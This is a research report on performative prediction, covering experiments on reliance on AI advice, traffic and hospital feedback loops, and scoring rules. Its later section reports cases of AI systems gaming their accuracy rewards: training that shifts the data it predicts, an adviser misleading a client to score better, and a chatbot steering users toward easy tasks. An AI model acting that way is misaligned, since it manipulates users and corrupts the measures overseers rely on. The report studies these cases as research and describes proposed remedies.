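In a one-round study with 601 people, between 42% and 45% left the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random generator filled the box. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62%, although they had no track record or other evidence to judge it by and the "AI" did not predict anything. Those who left the dollar did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than those who took the dollar, so perceived accuracy explained little about who acted on the prediction.

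In Study 4, 201 people made the choice in each of five rounds. The AI always predicted "only box B" for 100 of them and "both" for the other 101. After each round, participants saw the prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI's accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed.

The increase came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Box B was empty every time for this group, and more and more of them took both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% took box B alone, so the prediction was right for about 69% of the group. In the other group, the share who took only box B stayed about the same.

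Participants' average belief about the AI's accuracy stayed near 57.6%, with no significant trend. That sounds as if nobody noticed the improvement, but Naito and Shirado's regression results show two opposite trends:

| The AI always predicted | Accuracy in the last round | Believed accuracy, first round | Believed accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "both" | 69% | 56% | 60% |
| "only box B" | about 49% | 59% | 54% |

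The belief figures come from the fitted regression, and the 49% is derived from the overall accuracy. Belief rose by about 1.0 point per round where accuracy rose, and fell by about 1.3 points per round where the AI did no better than chance. People responded only weakly to what they saw. In the group where accuracy rose, the increase was about 20 points, but belief rose by only 4.

However, participants saw only their own results, not the group's accuracy. The "both" prediction was right every time for a participant who always took both boxes and wrong every time for one who always took box B alone. Participants also gave their last estimate after seeing only four of the five results.

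The experiment differs from a traffic forecast in two ways. Participants did not see the prediction before they chose. It affected them through the money in the box, and many may have just learned that box B was empty. The AI was also predicting each participant's own action, whereas a traffic app predicts what a crowd will do, and a single driver can hardly make that forecast come true. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can rise without any improvement in the model and that people give the model some credit for the rise. It does not show whether drivers would also give a traffic app credit if its accuracy rose because the shift was shrinking.

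### What do people learn from feedback?

In other experiments, the right answer was fixed, so people's reactions to the advice couldn't change whether it was correct. These experiments show how people judge a source of predictions when they see the results and when they don't.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether someone would want a second date after a speed-dating event. Participants answered first, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. They never learned who was right. The three models were each correct on 70% of the first 20 cases but were designed to agree with most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. On the next ten cases, where all three models gave the same predictions, people followed the model more if it had agreed with them more often.

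In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. Earlier agreement with the model then no longer had a significant effect, and people followed the model more if its accuracy had been 80% than if it had been 50%. A driver who sees only their own travel time is more like the people in the first experiment. The driver might trust an app because it confirms what they already thought about the roads, even if its predictions cause a large shift.

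Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly a bad record reduces reliance. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from an AI assistant on five of them. Some students discussed each of the five questions with the assistant. On the first four, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about. The table shows how many of the students who discussed the questions switched to the wrong answer on the fifth.

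| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much more on the assistant with the good record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. Two-thirds of the students who received feedback and used the assistant with the good record (top left figure) gave up a correct answer because they trusted the assistant, which had been right until then. A traffic app could mislead its users in the same way if it has been accurate for months and then gains enough new users to change the traffic.

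Other students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, which resembles a traffic display more than a conversation does. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% of students followed the hint after a good record and 6% after a bad one. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did.

In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, reliance also did not follow perceived accuracy. Students without feedback thought that an always-wrong assistant made mistakes more often than an always-right one, but they followed the two about equally often on the last question (89% and 90% of the time). In another experiment, students who got feedback could tell that an assistant was often wrong but not whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them. Similarly, a driver who sees that a forecast was wrong may not be able to tell whether the original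 estimate was poor or other drivers reacted to it, and the two explanations call for different corrections.

Showing people a forecast's errors does not necessarily make them use it less. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 people estimate the chance of a second date, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Some also received explanations of the AI's estimates, and some learned after each case what had really happened. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

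weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Ahn and colleagues measured the weight people gave an AI's prediction by how far they moved their own estimates toward it. Someone who goes from 40% to 55% after the AI predicts 60% has moved three quarters of the way, which is a weight of 0.75. Learning the outcomes raised this weight more than explanations did. Ahn and colleagues call the weight "behavioral trust", but this report calls it reliance because it measures what people did.

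Predictions improved only modestly, even though people relied more on the AI. Feedback made some people overshoot the AI's estimate and others move away from it. People who had followed the AI on one case and then found their own first estimate was better often went against its advice on later cases. The AI was better than people at this task, so feedback generally favored it. A self-defeating traffic forecast would often be far off, so the same kind of feedback might reduce reliance on it.

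Average beliefs may also hide how people respond. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, participants saw whether an AI had been right, then estimated its chance of being right in future. The paper compares the changes in these estimates with Bayes' rule. For example, someone who starts at 60%, and gives that belief as much weight as ten past results, should drop to 6/11, or about 55%, after seeing the AI fail once.

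On average, people's estimates changed about half as much as the rule required (a slope of 0.494). But 67.3% of the estimates didn't change at all. Among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to the full amount. People whose estimates didn't change may still have learned something, because they may have rounded their answers or not bothered to report a small change. Estimates were more likely to change after surprising results, so a shift that shrinks slowly may leave most people's stated trust unchanged.

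### Does more trust lead to more reliance?

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this step. Sixty people answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant made 30 decisions with an AI's recommendation and stated confidence. After each decision, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

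When participants' first answers differed from the AI's, they were more likely to switch to its answer if they had reported more trust after the previous decision. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.95, but they compare average switching rates at different trust levels, so individual decisions are much less predictable than these figures suggest. Trust was also not assigned at random, so other differences between participants, such as how much they know, may explain part of the relationship.

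Both high and low trust were associated with errors among the doctors. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then adjusted the AI's behaviour to each person's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation, and when trust was above 8, it gave reasons why it might be wrong. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% when trust was low and 36% when it was high. Making people wait ten seconds before a final answer also helped when trust was high. A message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

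A traffic app could also give its users a reason to doubt its forecast, but the effects would be harder to predict. A reason for doubt can improve a doctor's decision without changing the patient's disease. But if an app tells thousands of trusting drivers that road A may be busier than forecast, many will avoid it, and it may be quieter instead. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, a warning of this kind led almost every GPT agent to take the other road.

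### What counts as the right amount of reliance?

Research on AI advice usually defines appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition can lead to conflicting conclusions even when the advice can't affect the outcome. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet several studies using the usual definition attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which means they followed it too much.

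Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The appropriate level is what a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 80% of the 60 cases with a clear scan and 30% of the other 40.

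| Strategy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the doctor's answer | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI only when the scan is clear | 76 |

The last strategy is the best available, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. It still accepts 12 wrong recommendations and rejects 12 right ones. Those 24 cases would be mistakes under the usual definition, although nobody could have avoided them with the information available.

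Now suppose the doctor follows the AI in 80 cases, 56 with a clear scan and 24 without, and gets 64 right. If the doctor still followed it 80 times but chose the cases perfectly, 68 would be right. The doctor gets 12 fewer right than the best strategy would, 8 from following the AI too often and 4 from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by 16, the most correct answers that combining the two sources can add to the better source alone, which gives 50% and 25%.

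Under their definitions, the right answer is fixed before anyone acts, but on congested roads it depends on which road drivers take. Suppose 100 drivers can take road A or road B, and each road takes 10 minutes plus half a minute for every car on it. Thirty drivers plan to take road A and 70 plan to take road B. An app advises everyone to take road A.

| Drivers who switch to A | Cars on A | Time on A | Time on B | Average trip |
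|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 25 min | 45 min | 39 min |
| 10 | 40 | 30 min | 40 min | 36 min |
| 20 | 50 | 35 min | 35 min | 35 min |
| 40 | 70 | 45 min | 25 min | 39 min |
| 70 | 100 | 60 min | 10 min | 60 min |

If 10 drivers switch, road A is faster and the advice was right. By the usual definition, the 60 drivers who stayed on road B should have followed it. But if all of them had, everyone would have spent an hour on road A and the advice would have been wrong. The definition may be correct for any one driver, given what the others did, but it would not hold if all the drivers acted on it.

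A small change in how many drivers switch can also turn the advice to take road A from right for everyone to wrong for everyone. If 19 drivers switch, road A is one minute faster, but if 21 switch, road B is one minute faster. The average trip is almost exactly 35 minutes in both cases.

Guo and colleagues' idea of measuring reliance by its payoff can be applied here to the whole group of drivers. The average trip is shortest when 20 of the 70 drivers, or 29%, follow the app's advice. When 40 drivers switch, the excess reliance adds an average of 4 minutes per trip. The group could roughly reach the best level if each driver followed the advice with a probability of 29%, but this works only if they all do it. An individual driver can't work out this probability by checking whether the app was right yesterday.

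Counting how often people follow advice can also understate how much they rely on it. The GPT agents that avoided the recommended road after the warning would count as hardly relying on the broadcast, even though it determined nearly everything they did. A better test is to change what people see and check whether their choices change, toward the advice or away from it.

### How reliance changes the shift

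More reliance also changes the size of the shift. In the two-roads model, suppose that drivers who rely on the display respond to it point for point and the rest ignore it. The response coefficient r then equals the share of drivers who rely on the display, with a negative sign if they avoid crowds and a positive sign if they follow them. With a display of 70% and s at 50%, raising that share from 20% to 80% increases the shift from 24 points to 36 if these drivers avoid crowds, and reduces it from 16 points to 4 if they follow them.

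Suppose that the share of drivers who rely on the display is 100% minus twice the shift they saw last time. This rule is invented to reflect the idea that people rely more on a display that looks more accurate. The display stays at 70% throughout.

| Round | Reliance, avoiding crowds | Shift | Reliance, following crowds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 28 | 80% | 4 |
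| 3 | 44% | 28.8 | 92% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 42% | 28.5 | 97% | 0.6 |
| Long run | 43% | 28.6 | 100% | 0 |

If drivers avoid crowds, more of them use the forecast when the shift shrinks, and their reactions make it grow again. Reliance settles at 43%, and the forecast stays wrong by almost 29 points. If drivers follow crowds, they rely on the forecast more as it appears more accurate, which makes it appear more accurate again. The forecast ends up perfectly accurate, although only half of the drivers would have taken road A without it. House sellers who rely too much on a price estimate can make it look accurate in the same way.

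If people adjusted more slowly, as the belief experiments suggest they do, both processes would take longer but end at the same point. Displaying 50% would avoid the loop, because that figure would be correct however much people relied on it.

In the taxi game, the effect depends on how people use the display. In the earlier example with 300 taxis, the shift fell when more level-2 players avoided West. If the smaller error then persuaded those players to take the display at face value and go back to West, the shift would rise again, and the display would lose the accuracy that had led them to trust it.

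## Is a smaller shift a better result?

A forecast can become more accurate while the people it concerns end up worse off. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain disease, and 60 of 100 patients survive in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. A model learns these rates from the hospital's records. The hospital then withholds the treatment from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, to spare dying patients the burden of it. Group B no longer gets the treatment, and only 10 of its next 100 patients survive.

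| Group B | Everyone treated | First year of the rule | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Actual survival | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Shift | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Deaths per 100 patients | 70 | 90 | 90 |

In the first year of the rule, the shift at least shows that something has changed. Retraining reduces the shift to zero but doesn't prevent any deaths. The model's predictions for group B are now accurate, but 20 more of every 100 patients die than when the hospital treated everyone. The hospital can't discover the mistake from new records, because they no longer include anyone in group B who got the treatment.

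Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a similar hypothetical case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get the machine and dies, and after retraining the model estimates a 0% chance for such patients. If the machines later improve enough to help them, the hospital will not find out.

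### How an accuracy check can miss the harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard check can make the rule look like a success even before retraining. Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who survive from patients who die. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In the hospital example, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.77 in the first year of the rule because group B does worse while group A does as well as before.

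Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or nobody, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above a cutoff. The prediction depends on one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall after this change. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a rise in AUC means that patients with poor predictions have lost a treatment that helped them, whereas if it used to treat nobody, a rise means that patients with good predictions have gained one.

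These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so high accuracy there doesn't protect against harm. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

A helpful rule can fail the same check. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks, and a hospital starts giving a preventive drug to the high-risk group. Heart attacks in that group fall to 15. The AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 and the shift grows from 0 to 25 points, so a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it. But a lower AUC does not prove that the rule helped, because the AUC would also fall if the hospital had been giving everyone the drug and took it away from the low-risk group, whose heart attacks then increased.

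Another common check is calibration, which means that about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, either nobody's treatment changed or the change did not affect the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes a little too far, because stopping a treatment that doesn't prolong life can still spare patients its side effects.

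The retrained model in the hospital example also passes this test. It predicts 10% survival for group B, and because it only continues the existing rule, 10% survive both before and after the hospital installs it. The damage shows up only when these results are compared with those from the years when everyone got the treatment.

### Remedies and their costs

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or wards get the model and the others do not. In the example, 20 more of every 100 patients in group B would die in wards with the rule than in wards without it, however accurate the model was. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the best test but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

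A second remedy is to predict what would happen under each treatment. For group B, the model would predict 30% survival with treatment and 10% without. Suppose the figures for group A are 60% and 55%. Treatment would then save 20 of every 100 people in group B but only 5 in group A, so a hospital that could treat only half of its patients would see that its rule had favoured the wrong group. These forecasts also stay correct whatever the doctor decides, so there is no shift to remove. But estimating them requires either detailed trial data or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

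*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would keep the model's forecast for group B nearer to 30% and preserve the evidence that treatment helps, but under a 50% cutoff those patients would still go untreated until someone changed the rule. The method also needs patients whose outcomes the model did not influence. The paper points to cases in which doctors gave treatment despite a poor forecast, but a strictly enforced rule would leave no such cases.

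### When the most accurate forecast is the worse one

Suppose the hospital sets its cutoff at 25% instead of 50%. If the model predicts 30% survival for group B, the hospital treats the patients and 30% survive. If it predicts 10%, the hospital doesn't treat them and 10% survive. Both forecasts come true, and both are performatively stable, because retraining on the resulting records gives the same forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce give no reason to change them.

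Only the 10% forecast is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest error once its effect on patients is counted. Its expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per patient, compared with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 30% forecast. A hospital that kept retraining on its records would stay at 30%, but if it searched for the most accurate model possible, it would switch to 10%, and 20 more patients in every 100 would die.

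Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering explains where the gain in accuracy comes from. Learning means fitting the existing data better, and steering means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Moving from 30% to 10% changes the error as follows:

- learning: 0.25 − 0.21 = +0.04
- steering: 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16

The 10% forecast describes the patients as they were less accurately, with an error of 0.25 instead of 0.21. It ends up with a lower error only because a group in which nearly everyone dies is easier to predict.

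Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is easier to check than optimality, because checking it requires only the data that the model produces. To confirm optimality, a hospital would have to know how patients would fare under every alternative, including forecasts that would deny them treatment. The mathematics also allows a loss that counts deaths instead of prediction errors, and under that loss the 30% forecast would be optimal.

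### Can a reward for accuracy make people more predictable?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasters who are scored on accuracy. Proper scoring rules reward honesty when a forecast doesn't influence the outcome. The paper proves that when a forecast does influence the outcome, the one with the best expected score is generally not one that comes true.

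In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the actual probability of a run is:

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This gives three self-consistent forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds a fourth forecast and the expected squared error of each.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Shift | Squared error |
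|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 points | 0.054 |

A forecast that probably saves the bank scores no better on squared error than one that probably ruins it. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error, but retraining would not lead the newspaper to that forecast. If it copied the actual probability of a run after each forecast into the next one, its forecasts would approach 10% if the first was below 60%, and 90% if the first was above 60%.

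Whether a machine-learning system finds such a strategy depends on how its developers train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in an early paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. A program that adjusted only to its latest errors kept predicting values near zero and did not exploit this effect.

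The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5, although the measure of accuracy had not changed. Programs that happened to make their own later predictions easier went on to have lower errors, so more of them survived the selection.

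Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles users will click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation was designed to include drift, so the experiment shows only that a training method can increase it. The increase appeared only among programs with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit their influence on users. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, worked in the simpler tests but failed on the news site.

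*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows how an adviser can get a better score by misleading a client. The adviser predicts the result of each option before the client chooses one. Suppose the first option succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, an honest adviser expects a score of −0.69, because the client picks the first option. An adviser who falsely gives the first option a 20% chance of success expects a better score, −0.56, because the client then picks the second option, whose likely failure is easier to predict.

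Hudson trained small neural networks in a simulated version of this problem with eight options. They became very accurate about whichever option the client chose, but their accuracy across all the options rose early and then fell, and the client's results stopped improving. The remedy was to score two predictors against each other. If one steers the client towards a predictable option, prediction becomes easier for both, so neither gains an advantage. With this scoring, the client's results kept improving. However, Hudson deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the client's choice, and the proof that the remedy works assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities.

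Evidence closer to real services is less direct. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates recommendation systems using data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm. In the Amazon data, users' purchases became more than twice as similar with some systems when everyone followed the recommendations as when nobody did. In the Last.fm data, similarity rose by at most about 15%. The simulations do not test whether a reward for accuracy causes these increases.

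*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can also make its work easier, for example by offering simple follow-up tasks at the end of its answers. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 50% to 90%, its overall success rate rises from 72.5% to 90.5%, even though it is no better at either kind of task.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove the incentive. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never select a version because of what its published predictions had caused. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a separate program would choose among them using criteria that people can inspect, and it could withhold a forecast likely to cause harm. For the bank, such criteria could favour the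 10% forecast. The paper offers requirements and proofs but no working system, and its guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes. The hospital in the earlier example made that kind of mistake, since nothing in its model favoured more deaths.

### The case for accuracy

There are still strong reasons to aim for accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody can draw useful conclusions from a forecast if the actual probability of the event may be far above or below the published one. A correct public forecast also helps people coordinate. For example, a depositor who expects others to leave their money in the bank has little reason to withdraw. The equilibrium that people reach by responding to a correct forecast is sometimes also the best result for the group, as in Noussair and Qiao's route game.

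But an equilibrium can also be far from the best result. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a highway that always takes 60 minutes and a short cut that takes 0.6 minutes for each car on it. If an app correctly forecasts that all 100 will take the short cut, the short cut takes 60 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. If only 50 took it, their trip would take 30 minutes and the average for all drivers would fall to 45. There is no shift under the accurate forecast, but the average trip is 15 minutes longer than if the drivers split evenly.

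The app could try to divert drivers by exaggerating the traffic on the short cut, but those who took it anyway would find out. Fybish and Susnjak summarise Khosrowi's argument that letting values shape a forecast can destroy its credibility, while trying only to cancel out the forecast's influence may waste a chance to do good. It is often better to forecast honestly and change what people do with the forecast. A toll could divert drivers from the short cut without deceiving them, and the hospital could have kept its accurate 30% forecast and treated group B.

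### What to report beside the shift

An operator should first report the outcome that people care about, such as deaths or travel times, for each group separately. In the taxi game's main experiment, the average shift was smaller with full feedback, yet the share of possible pickups that drivers achieved fell slightly over the rounds. Averages can also hide unequal outcomes. In Ezaki and colleagues' groups with 15 AI agents, the agents' trips took 37 minutes longer than the people's.

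The operator should compare these outcomes with those of similar people who did not get the forecast, preferably chosen at random. A comparison with earlier years is weaker, because treatments or traffic may have changed for other reasons. The operator should also report what people did in response to the forecast. In the hospital example, the share of group B that got treatment fell from 100% to zero. Reporting that fall would have given a warning before the first survival figures arrived. It would also have shown that the hospital had stopped collecting evidence about treatment in that group.

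Reports should give the accuracy of each version of the model before it was retrained, along with the dates of all updates. Otherwise the hospital's 20-point error will be missing from the figures once the new model is in use. The dates also help to show whether the model or its users changed. Naito and Shirado warn that people who see an AI's accuracy rise may conclude that it has become more capable, when in their experiment only the participants had adapted. Testing a chatbot on a fixed set of tasks would show whether it had improved or its users had switched to easier requests.

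Balcarcel and colleagues write that the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline for medical prediction models does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the monitoring plans of American and European medical regulators focus on predictive performance.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a suitable format in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. In a Reward Report, which they keep updating, developers record what a system optimises, which measures they considered and what would make them revise the report. The hospital could state in advance that a rise in deaths in either group will trigger a review of the treatment rule, even if the model's accuracy is improving.
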